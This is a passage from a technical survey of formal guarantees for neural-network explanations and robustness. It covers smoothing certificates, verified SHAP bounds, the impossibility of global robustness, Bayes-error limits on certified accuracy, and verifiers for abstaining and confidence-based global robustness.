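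The guarantee is small, though. The gap can't exceed 1, so at λ = 1/4 the certificate covers at most two features, and each image in the experiments has 64 patches. Lowering λ to 1/8 raises the limit to four, but the model then receives only an eighth of each image on average, and its accuracy falls. The drop was especially large for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. When Xue and colleagues attacked the smoothed models, the predictions often stayed the same even after changes to as much as half the input, so the certificates may be very conservative.

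The biggest limitation is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed model. If a hospital certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original, it has no guarantee about the predictions its doctors see.

Jin and colleagues avoid this by sampling the original model. They reveal random sets of up to r hidden features and estimate how often the class stays the same. This works for large r, but it can miss the kind of failure in the goldfish example. They divide each image into 196 patches and keep 49, leaving 147 hidden. Suppose one of the hidden patches changes the class whenever it is revealed. With r = 3, there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three patches, and only 10,732 include that patch. The explanation is therefore 98% stable, even though revealing that patch alone changes the class.

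Jin and colleagues prove that violations are probably rare if an unbroken run of samples is unchanged. They also say that such a run can certify "hard stability", their term for a class that never changes, but this is a stronger claim than their theorem supports.

### Proofs about importance scores

*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) presents EVA, which derives importance scores from the kind of bounds that verifiers compute. EVA first bounds how far any rival class's score could rise above the predicted class's score within the perturbation region. It then holds one feature or patch fixed, recomputes the bound, and uses the drop as the importance of that feature or patch.

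Suppose the bound is 2.0 with everything free, 0.5 with patch A fixed and 1.8 with patch B fixed. A then scores 1.5 and B scores 0.2. Unlike LIME's samples, the bounds cover every input in the region. But they may be loose, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't a bound on the true difference. If the real worst cases were 1.0 with everything free and 0.4 with A fixed, A's true score would be 0.6. The bound with A fixed is also still above zero, so it doesn't rule out an adversarial example. If fixing some set of patches brought the bound below zero, that set would be sufficient, which would be a much stronger result than any of the scores.

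*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on SHAP values. With n features, each feature's SHAP value is a weighted average over 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others. Computing this average exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

The algorithm groups the combinations and bounds the feature's effect across each whole group at once. It starts with one group of weight 1. Splitting that group by whether some other feature is fixed gives two groups of weight 1/2 each. If the effect lies between 0.1 and 0.5 in one group and is exactly 0.2 in the other, the SHAP value must lie between 0.15 and 0.35. Further splits narrow the range until it is precise enough or the computer runs out of time or memory.

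For a digit image divided into 64 squares, the program computed exact values in 34 seconds. There are more than 10¹⁹ combinations of squares, but the network's output was constant over many of them. On tables of data, the program found exact values for up to 25 features. For one dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output. It couldn't compute tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features is a poor guide to whether it will finish.

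These bounds prove which of two features has the higher SHAP value when their ranges don't overlap. They also let researchers measure the error of faster estimates. But an exact SHAP value is exact only for the chosen background data, which supply the values of features that aren't fixed. Different background data can give a different SHAP value. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP and say they aren't trying to defend its foundations.

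Proving that an attribution score is correct, or that it barely changes, doesn't prove that the prediction is stable. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 and approves a loan when the output is above 0. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 0.01, so the model approves the loan. With a background of zeros, the exact SHAP values are 0.51 and 0.5. If x₁ falls by 0.02, the exact SHAP values become 0.49 and 0.5. They have hardly changed, but the model now rejects the loan.

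In the table below, "runs" means runs of the model.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Cost | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic sufficient set, computed exactly (Wäldchen and colleagues) | The distribution matches the changes that matter | Finding a smallest set is NPᴾᴾ-hard in general | With these features fixed, at least a share p of changes keep the prediction |
| Anchors (Ribeiro and colleagues) | As above, and the sample wasn't a lucky one | 13 s per digit and 26 s per traffic sign in Wu's test | The rule probably keeps the prediction for at least 95% of changes |
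| Smoothing certificate (Xue and colleagues) | The deployed model is the smoothed one, and features are only hidden or revealed | 64 runs per prediction, and lower accuracy | Revealing up to r more features never changes the smoothed model's class |
| Sampled stability (Jin and colleagues) | All sets of up to r revealed features are equally likely | 59 unchanged runs for a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence | At most 5% of these sets probably change the class |
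| EVA | The region contains the changes that matter | One set of bounds for each feature or patch | Fixing this feature lowers the computed worst-case bound by this much |
| Verified SHAP (Boetius and colleagues) | The background data are appropriate | Seconds to minutes for some small problems, while others don't finish | The feature's SHAP value lies within this range |

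## Why local proofs do not add up to a globally robust model

Every guarantee so far covers the surroundings of one input. The simplest definition of global robustness requires that no two inputs within ε of each other get different classes:

for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

A model that gives every input the same class is globally robust at any radius ε. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that if the features are real numbers, no other model is globally robust, however small ε is.

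### Halving the distance between two classes

If a classifier gives inputs a and b different classes, the midpoint between them must differ in class from at least one of them. The segment from the midpoint to that input can then be halved in the same way. Repeating this eventually gives two points within ε of each other that still get different classes.

If the halving goes on forever, the ends close in on a single point z. Any region around z, however small, eventually contains both ends, and at least one of them gets a different class from z. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at z for any radius above zero. Izza and Marques-Silva prove directly that such a point exists on the line, while halving also provides a way to find it.

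If brightness runs from 0 to 1, any two images are at most 1 apart in l∞ distance. Ten halvings of the segment between two differently classified images therefore bring its ends within 0.001 of each other. Refuting global robustness at that radius takes 12 runs of the model and no verifier.

The argument requires every point on the line to be an allowed input. It also works for a curved set of inputs, as long as the set is in one piece, because a chain of short steps within the set can replace the line. But if the allowed inputs form pieces more than ε apart, a model can give each piece its own class and still satisfy the definition.

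The result also holds for features that change in fixed steps. If a model with yes/no features puts inputs a and b in different classes, then changing a into b one feature at a time must change the class at some step. The inputs just before and after that step differ in a single feature, so every non-constant model fails to be globally robust at l0 radius 1, the smallest radius that allows any change. This assumes that all combinations of feature values are possible. Constraints that forbid some of them could block every route from a to b, a case that Izza and Marques-Silva leave to future work.

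In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) pointed out that a useful model can't be locally robust at every point. They changed the definition of robustness so that the model may decline to answer near a decision boundary.

### Five training points and one threshold

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with a classifier that has one feature. The training inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard machine-learning library learned this rule from them:

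class 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0; otherwise class 0.

The class changes at x ≈ 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away, so the classifier is locally robust at all five training points for any radius smaller than that. Testing only those points would give a perfect score. But the classifier is not locally robust at the threshold for any radius, because it assigns class 1 to the threshold itself and class 0 to points just below it.

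The inputs that fail at a given radius form a band around the threshold. The band takes up about 1% of the range from 0 to 1 at radius 0.005, and 20% at radius 0.1, where it includes the training point 0.7. The theorem guarantees that the band exists, but does not determine its width or whether any real input falls inside it.

The same holds for explanations. At radius 0.005, the minimal explanation is empty for all five training points, but at the threshold it is {x} for every radius. Izza and Marques-Silva show that every non-constant classifier with real-valued features has inputs whose minimal explanation is non-empty at every radius, so finding empty explanations for many inputs does not prove that the next one will be empty.

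### A counterexample for each of 13 networks

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for violations in 13 binarized networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs one of two values. They chose this type because solvers can handle larger binarized networks than ordinary ones. Eight classified handwritten digits and five classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had between 1,100 and 6,244 neurons.

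The program encodes two copies of the same network and requires their inputs to lie within the radius of each other. A solver then searches for a pair of inputs on which the copies disagree. Under the l0 distance, the inputs could differ in only one of their 784 or 3,072 numbers. Under l∞, each number could differ by about one brightness step. The solver found such a pair for every network under both distances. Most searches took a few seconds, and the slowest took 158 seconds.

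The theorem already guaranteed that such pairs exist, so the experiment mainly shows how quickly a solver can find one. It doesn't show that the pairs look like digits or photographs, because the solver searched every possible input and both members of a pair could be pure noise.

Even a pair built from real images may not reveal a fault in the model. A handwritten "3" can be turned into a "7" by copying over one pixel at a time. If the model classifies both digits correctly, its answer must change between two images that differ in one pixel. Both images are mixtures of a "3" and a "7", and neither has an obviously right answer. The definition therefore counts this change as a failure, even though any useful digit classifier must make one like it.

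### How little of the input space the proofs cover

An l∞ ball of radius 0.1 spans at most 0.2 of each pixel's range. With 784 pixels, it fills at most

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the space of possible images. A billion such proofs would cover at most 10⁻⁵³⁹ of it.

More computing power would not let local proofs cover the whole space, unless the model gives every image the same class. Suppose that a finite number of these balls did cover the space, each with a proof that the model's class doesn't change inside it. Balls that touch share at least one image, so they must have the same class. Because the space has no gaps, a chain of touching balls would link any ball to any other, so all of them would have the same class.

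A non-empty verified explanation covers even less of the input space. If the features it fixes are continuous, its region is a flat slice with zero volume, and a million such slices still have zero volume. Stored images have 256 brightness levels, so for them the share is above zero. A digit explanation of VeriX's average length, which fixes 181 pixels and lets the rest change by up to 5%, covers about 10⁻¹⁰⁴⁵ of all possible images.

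These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because nearly all of the space is random noise that no camera would record, and proofs about such images aren't needed. A better measure is the share of images in actual use that fall inside a proven region. For handwritten digits, this share is probably also close to zero, apart from the tested images and slightly altered copies of them. To fall inside the region, another person's "7" would have to match the tested one to within 0.1 at all 784 pixels, and shifting a stroke by one pixel is enough to break the match.

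### Is certification futile?

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They also criticize a yearly competition in which verifiers try to prove local robustness around sampled inputs, and call any finding that a network is robust "necessarily incorrect".

The second charge is wrong if the result concerns only the sampled input, as local robustness does by definition. The one-feature classifier is locally robust at 0.7 with radius 0.005, because every input from 0.695 to 0.705 gets class 1. Its failure at 0.6946 is outside that range. The failure refutes only the inference from "robust at these inputs" to "robust", which people do make but a verifier's output doesn't require. Recent work on verifiers makes only the narrower claim. For example, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines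 local robustness around a given reference input and tests its tool on 500 separate problems.

The first charge depends on what "certify" means. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The definition requires a guarantee at any input that the prediction is constant "within some set around" that input. This lets the set shrink as the input approaches a boundary, whereas the formula that Izza and Marques-Silva refute uses one ε for all inputs. If the set can shrink, the one-feature classifier still fails the definition, but only at the threshold itself and not in a band around it.

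Another reply is that inputs near a boundary may never occur in use, but Izza and Marques-Silva answer, as before, that an unlikely input is still possible. They also see little value in guarantees for a finite list of inputs, because if we knew all the inputs in advance, we wouldn't need a learned model.

That is a fair objection to a list of inputs, but engineers often know limits on the inputs without knowing the inputs themselves. Suppose the one feature is a sensor reading that, by design, always lies between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.8 and 1. The classifier assigns both classes on this domain, and its answer stays the same even if noise shifts a reading by up to 0.1. This robustness claim is only as strong as the evidence that readings between 0.5 and 0.8 don't occur.

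### How far apart real classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such gaps in four image datasets by measuring the l∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the radius researchers typically use for each dataset.

| Dataset | Typical radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
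|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets, the training figures leave out a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

Yang and colleagues prove that gaps like these make it possible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays correct. This result is compatible with Izza and Marques-Silva's theorem because the classifier still has boundaries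 and is not globally robust. Those boundaries run through the empty space between the classes.

Leino and colleagues show that a model can be locally robust at radius ε around two inputs with different classes only if the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both classes. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different classes are 0.212 apart, so no model can be correct and robust around every training image at a radius of 0.106 or more.

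Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples of images rather than the whole distribution, and adding images can only bring the closest pair closer together. The l∞ distance also makes large gaps easy to find, because two images are 0.737 apart if they differ by that much at a single pixel. Sixty thousand images of random static with random labels would almost certainly be as well separated as the handwritten digits, yet nobody could train a model to predict the label of a new one. The gaps show that a robust classifier exists for these images, but they don't show that training will find one that works on others. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods did much worse on test images than on training images.

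The measured gap is also a poor guide to choosing a training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained networks at different radii. The best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came at less than a fifth of the radius implied by the gap, and on a simple two-feature dataset it came at about twice that radius.

Other image collections seem nearly as clean as these four. *OCCAM* (2024) found no identical images with different labels in CIFAR-10, 4 among 40,000 images in Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 in ImageNet-1K. But such conflicts may be rarer in images than in other data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found almost identical examples with different labels in five of 13 datasets, most of which have yes/no features. Separating the classes in the worst of these five required removing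 about a third of the examples. Loan datasets probably have the same problem, since two people can submit identical applications and only one of them repay.

### When classes overlap

Suppose a tenth of all applicants fill in the form identically, and 80% of that group repay. Any model has to give them all the same answer, so it gets at least 2% of all applicants wrong. The lowest error any classifier can achieve on a distribution is called the Bayes error.

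Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, ask how much accuracy a model must lose to be robust. A model that is correct throughout the region around an input is also correct at a random point in it, so certified accuracy can't exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly shifted inputs. Random shifts blur the classes into each other, and Zhang and Sun prove that they never lower the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. On two artificial datasets, shifts within an l∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%, which limits certified accuracy to about 91% and 90%.

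Their best-known estimate, which is much lower, is that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l∞ radius 2/255. They give 62.84% as the best result by 2023. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) has since reported an average of 64.43% over six training runs. Results that approach 67.49% without reaching it are consistent with either a true limit or slow progress.

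The number is doubtful because the formula behind it, as printed, can set the limit too low. The formula extends the simple blurring argument by also counting inputs near the boundary as failures. Suppose half the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and belong to class 0, and the other half are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and belong to class 1. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly, even after any change of up to 0.08, so 100% accuracy is possible at that radius. The formula gives a limit of 98.75% because it counts blurred inputs near the boundary instead of the original ones.

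Zhang and Sun also had to estimate the distribution of CIFAR-10 images from a sample. Their method treats each known image as the centre of a small cloud of likely images. Because each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the estimated overlap between classes could depend heavily on the width of those clouds.

De Palma's own results add to the doubt. One of the networks, trained against attacks but not for verification, withstood a strong attack on 73.26% of the test images at the same radius. Either the attack missed adversarial examples for nearly six in every hundred images, or 67.49% is not a limit on robustness. The verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images for that network. Low certified accuracy can therefore reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than overlap between classes.

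Some older figures also leave the question open. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses smoothed models and the l2 distance, which is straight-line distance. It reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 81% at radius 0.25 and 63% at radius 0.5. These certificates hold with high probability, not certainty. A change of up to 2/255 in every number in an image has an l2 length of at most 0.435, which falls between the two radii.

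Zhang and Sun answer the class-separation argument by saying that taking or compressing a photograph always loses information, so some overlap between classes is inevitable. They point out that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images ended up without a single agreed label. This disagreement shows that people find such small images hard to read, but it is weaker evidence that almost the same pixels could come from either a cat or a dog, which a limit on robustness requires.

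Zhang and Sun also calculate a stricter limit, using a definition that requires every true label near an input to match the prediction. In the loan example, the entire tenth with identical forms would count as failures, lowering the limit from 98% to 90%. They acknowledge that researchers don't measure certified accuracy this way and that published figures could exceed the stricter limit. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), finds that the Bayes error still sets a limit when a small share of changes is allowed to break the prediction, but this limit corresponds to a much smaller region.

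### Which claims survive

If "this network is certified robust at radius 2/255" refers to every possible image, it is false for any network that assigns images to more than one class. This follows from a theorem that doesn't depend on data or on how the network works, so a better verifier or training method can't make the claim true for such a network.

A proof about one input remains valid even if other inputs lie on the decision boundary, and so does a count of such proofs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of a validation set for which a verifier proves robustness. Extending that proportion to new images takes a statistical argument. Likewise, a thousand verified explanations support only a thousand separate statements, each about a single prediction.

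A claim about all inputs can still hold if it specifies a domain with real gaps between the classes, like the sensor that never reports a value between 0.5 and 0.8. Supporting the claim requires both evidence that the gaps exist and a proof that the model's boundaries run through them. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that some image datasets have suitable gaps, but they don't show where any given network puts its boundaries.

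The Bayes error limits certified accuracy wherever classes overlap, but the 67.49% figure for CIFAR-10 is too uncertain to justify accepting a low score or giving up on a better one.

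## Proving robustness over a whole input space

No useful classifier can always give two inputs within ε of each other the same class. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions that a useful classifier can meet and that still cover every input, or at least every realistic one.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain, which means that it returns no class for some inputs. Their condition is

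for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x), or the classifier abstains on x or on x′.

Any two inputs that get different classes must then be more than ε apart.

The earlier one-feature classifier changes class at about 0.6946. For ε = 0.05, it satisfies the condition if it abstains on every input from 0.6696 to 0.7196, including both ends, because every input below this band is more than 0.05 from every input above it. The band covers 5% of the interval from 0 to 1.

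The band also contains the training point 0.7, so the classifier no longer classifies one of its five training examples. A threshold at 0.55, midway between the training points 0.4 and 0.7, would need an equally wide band, but that band would contain no training points. The share of real inputs that fall in the band therefore matters more than its width.

Small changes can still turn an answer into an abstention. The classifier assigns the input 0.73 to class 1, but lowering the input by 0.02 makes the classifier abstain. An attacker who can change inputs by 0.05 can't make it output class 0 for this input, but can make it abstain.

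To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues' networks, called GloRo Nets, use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each score can change. Suppose the score of class i changes by at most Kᵢ per unit of distance, and class j has the highest score. Within distance r, the score of j can fall by at most Kⱼr, and the score of i can rise by at most Kᵢr. The network answers j only if

scoreⱼ > scoreᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r for every other class i.

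Every input that gets an answer is therefore locally robust at radius r. Two such inputs with different classes must be more than 2r apart, so r = ε/2 is enough for the global condition. The one-feature classifier's score rises by 0.932 per unit, and applying the same rule to it with r = 0.025 gives exactly the band above.

The smallest Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so GloRo Nets use an upper bound, found by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the l2 distance between two inputs. This bound can be much too high. The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 always outputs 0.5, so its true constant is 0. But each of its two layers can stretch distances by a factor of √2, so the bound is 2.

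Leino and colleagues deal with this during training by counting abstention as a wrong answer for every training image, so the network can do well only if its bound is small. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 15.8, compared with roughly ten million for an ordinary network. They also prove that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants can certify a finite set of inputs, there is a classifier that gives the same predictions and can certify all those inputs with one global constant. The proof doesn't show that training will find this classifier.

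| Images | l2 radius r | Correct if it never abstained | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The network would classify another 18.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but it abstains on them. An ordinary network got 85.7% right, so training for small constants also lowered accuracy. In return, certification is very fast. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

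The percentages describe test images, while the condition itself covers all possible images, including random noise. A network that always abstains satisfies it perfectly.

The guarantee also depends on the code that computes the constants. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. One problem is power iteration, the usual way to estimate how much a layer stretches distances. It repeatedly applies the layer to a trial vector and measures the stretch, so it can underestimate the maximum if it stops too early. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged. Its maximum stretch is 2, but power iteration that starts from (0, 1) will always return 1. The abstention band would then be half as wide as it should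 be. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that can prove a program meets its specification.

### Robustness only for confident predictions

A second approach leaves the network as it is and requires robustness only where the network is confident. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the predicted class's lead, meaning its score minus the highest rival score. For a chosen class, their condition is

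for every x in that class with a lead of at least δ, and every allowed change from x to x′, class(x′) = class(x).

Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ that makes this true. If we treat the one-feature classifier's distance from zero as its lead, the smallest δ for ε = 0.05 is about 0.047. This δ excludes inputs within 0.05 of the threshold on either side, a band twice as wide as the abstention band. The band is wider because a confident input must now keep its class even if the changed input has low confidence.

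VHAGaR turns the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which ReLUs are active. VHAGaR looks for relations between them that rule out many combinations, and it searches for inputs that the model classifies confidently but that a small change can flip to another class. Each such input gives a lower limit on δ, while the solver's proof gives an upper limit. The user can stop at any time, leaving the values between the two limits undecided.

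One experiment tested how confidently a convolutional network must classify a digit image as "2" to guarantee that blackening a three-by-three-pixel square in the centre can't change the classification to "3". VHAGaR found the exact confidence threshold, δ, within three hours, while Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, still had a gap of 86.6 between its upper and lower limits. Two sampling methods put δ at about a third of its true value, so anyone who relied on them would have trusted many predictions that the black square can flip. Across all the experiments, on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

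The value of δ means little by itself, because multiplying every score by ten makes δ ten times larger without changing any prediction. A useful report would also give the share of real inputs with a lead of at least δ, because the guarantee is useless in practice if no real input has a lead that large.

Confidence can also be expressed as a percentage using the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This measure has a similar weakness. Dividing all the scores by a large enough number leaves every prediction the same but pulls the percentages together until no input reaches, say, 80%, so the condition holds only because it applies to no inputs.

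*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced the first automatic verifier for conditions of this kind, which also include a version of fairness. Showing that a two-safety property is violated takes two runs of the network, whereas one run is enough for local robustness. A successor paper, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), puts the earlier verifier's limit at 15 ReLUs.

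Athavale and colleagues also found that the original condition can fail for networks that seem secure. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60%. The original condition counts this as a failure, even if the system rejects all predictions below 80%. They therefore require both predictions to be confident:

for all x and x′ within ε of each other, if both have confidence above τ, class(x′) = class(x).

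This is Leino and colleagues' condition for a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less. The proof is therefore useful only if the deployed system rejects those predictions, including the 60% "cat", instead of acting on them.

Their tool, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network together and tracks the difference between them. Analysing each run separately and then subtracting the ranges would give very loose bounds, for the same reason that interval arithmetic failed on the toy network. TwoSafe also has to describe all the allowed pairs without adding impossible ones. For one feature between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

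x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together, and b and c move them apart by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues prove that this produces every allowed pair and no others. They checked the core of their soundness argument with the proof assistant Isabelle.

TwoSafe handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 input features. The test networks include one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognizes human activity from wearable devices. This is a big improvement on 15 ReLUs, but far below the roughly 230,000 in the largest network with a published verified explanation.

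### Limiting how far the scores can move

Decision boundaries cause no trouble if the condition concerns scores instead of classes:

for all x and x′ in the domain with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, |score(x′) − score(x)| ≤ δ.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trace this approach to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on Reluplex. The approach suits networks that output a number, such as a cruise control system's acceleration command, where a tiny change in a sensor reading should not cause hard braking.

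Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that the condition doesn't guarantee an unchanged class, but it does for inputs the model classifies confidently enough. If no score can change by more than δ, an input keeps its class when its top score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ. Bounding the change in scores therefore also gives a confidence threshold, though probably a higher one than VHAGaR would find.

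Ordinary verifiers examine one run of a network at a time, so they cannot directly compare two runs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) addresses this by attaching small, hand-built networks that generate the inputs to be compared and test the resulting outputs. Other tools are designed to handle pairs of runs. GROCET, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) present in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, runs two copies of a network and bounds the difference between them at every neuron. If a ReLU's input differs by d between the copies, its output differs by an amount between 0 and d. GROCET replaces this relation with linear bounds and works back from the output to the input.

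In experiments that Wang and colleagues call preliminary, GROCET computed bounds for networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden neurons. The method is sound but incomplete. It can also penalize large differences during training. For one CIFAR-10 network, this made the bound more than ten times better but lowered accuracy on test images.

SABRE, a more recent tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first runs an existing verifier that doesn't split the problem. If the resulting bounds are too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is larger in the first copy and one where it is larger in the second. In each case the neuron's output difference can still lie anywhere between 0 and d, so splitting never makes the method complete.

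| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |

The last column adds the problems SABRE settled to those the existing verifier had already settled. The total is 319 of 817, or 39%, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. Splitting accounts for 204 of them. SABRE's choice of split isn't always best. On CIFAR-10, splitting on the ReLUs of a single copy, as ordinary verifiers do, settled 31 problems, compared with 23 for SABRE.

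Fukuda and colleagues' image results cover only a small part of the input space. The domain is a small box around one image, in which each pixel may change by 2 to 12 of 256 brightness levels. The two inputs they compare differ by at most one to three levels per pixel, so the proof covers only pairs of slightly altered copies of the same picture. Only the aircraft problems use the operating range from the original benchmark, and those networks have 305 neurons.

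### Restricting the claim to realistic inputs

All the conditions so far give random noise the same importance as a photograph. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images, and a proof over all images covers the meaningful ones anyway. As a result, a noisy image that nobody will ever submit can raise δ and leave more real predictions without a guarantee.

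Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a generative model to say which images count. A generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image. They train one generator G for each class and require

P(for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε, class(G(z′)) is the generator's class) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε limits the change to the random numbers, not to the pixels. Similar lists of numbers usually produce similar images, so a change within ε might alter the slant of a digit and change many pixel values a lot. The claim doesn't cover changes the generator never produces, such as sensor noise.

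Connecting the generator to the classifier gives one larger network that a verifier can check. Fijalkow and Gupta proposed drawing about 10,000 random lists and proving local robustness around each, which would estimate the probability to within roughly one percentage point. At 30 seconds per proof, this would take about three and a half days for a single classifier. They judged that the verifiers of the time could not handle a broad comparison, so they searched for failures instead. Their attacks found failures in less than a minute on classifiers with three hidden layers of at most 512 neurons.

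A verifier could in principle check every list within some limits without sampling, but the proof would probably fail because the generator produces some bad images. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the images were unrecognizable or misidentified. No classifier can be expected to get those right, so it makes sense to allow a failure rate δ.

The answer also depends on which generator produces the images. One classifier correctly classified 99.80% of the ordinary test set and 99.38% of the images from a generator trained on the standard digits. When the generator's training set also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the classifier's accuracy fell to 93.80%. Fijalkow and Gupta argue that the choice of generator matters little, because two generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave similar results. But both halves came from the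 same collection, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of training the generator on a different kind of image.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the generator with a probabilistic program, a series of random choices that an expert can design. A program for handwritten characters might choose the strokes first, then their positions and thickness. The quantity of interest is

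risk = P(some x′ within r of x violates the robustness condition),

where the program produces x. This risk would cover adversarial changes, but Li and colleagues estimate a relaxed version. It counts x as a failure only if more than a share t of the random changes around it break the condition. They plot the share of inputs that pass against t, in what they call a cumulative robustness curve.

The method only needs to run the network, so it suits networks too large for a verifier. It gives a statistical estimate instead of a proof, and an input with a rare adversarial example can pass at any t above zero. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs the program generates, which may differ from those the system receives in use.

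### Explanations as rules

Verified explanations can also cover more than the surroundings of one input. If the features left free may take any value, the explanation is a rule that holds for every input that matches it. For example, if "work experience and good grades" explains why the model admits one student, the model will also admit every other applicant with both.

If all the features are yes/no, a rule that fixes k of them covers 1/2ᵏ of the input space, however many features there are in total. The explanation for the Republican congressman fixes nine votes, so it covers 128 of the 65,536 possible voting records, or one in 512.

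With continuous features, fixing even one gives a rule that covers zero volume. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a small network that shows how to do better. Its three features each lie between 0 and 4, and its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 3) gets class 1, and its minimal explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. Only x₂ is free, so this explanation covers a single line through the cube of possible inputs.

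The inflated explanations mentioned earlier widen the fixed values of a minimal explanation into ranges, as far as the proof permits. A program does this one feature at a time, and the order matters. In this network, class 1 is certain for every value of x₂ exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16. If the program widens x₁ first, it can go down to 1/6 while x₃ stays at 3. That leaves no room to lower x₃, so the rule becomes

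1/6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4,

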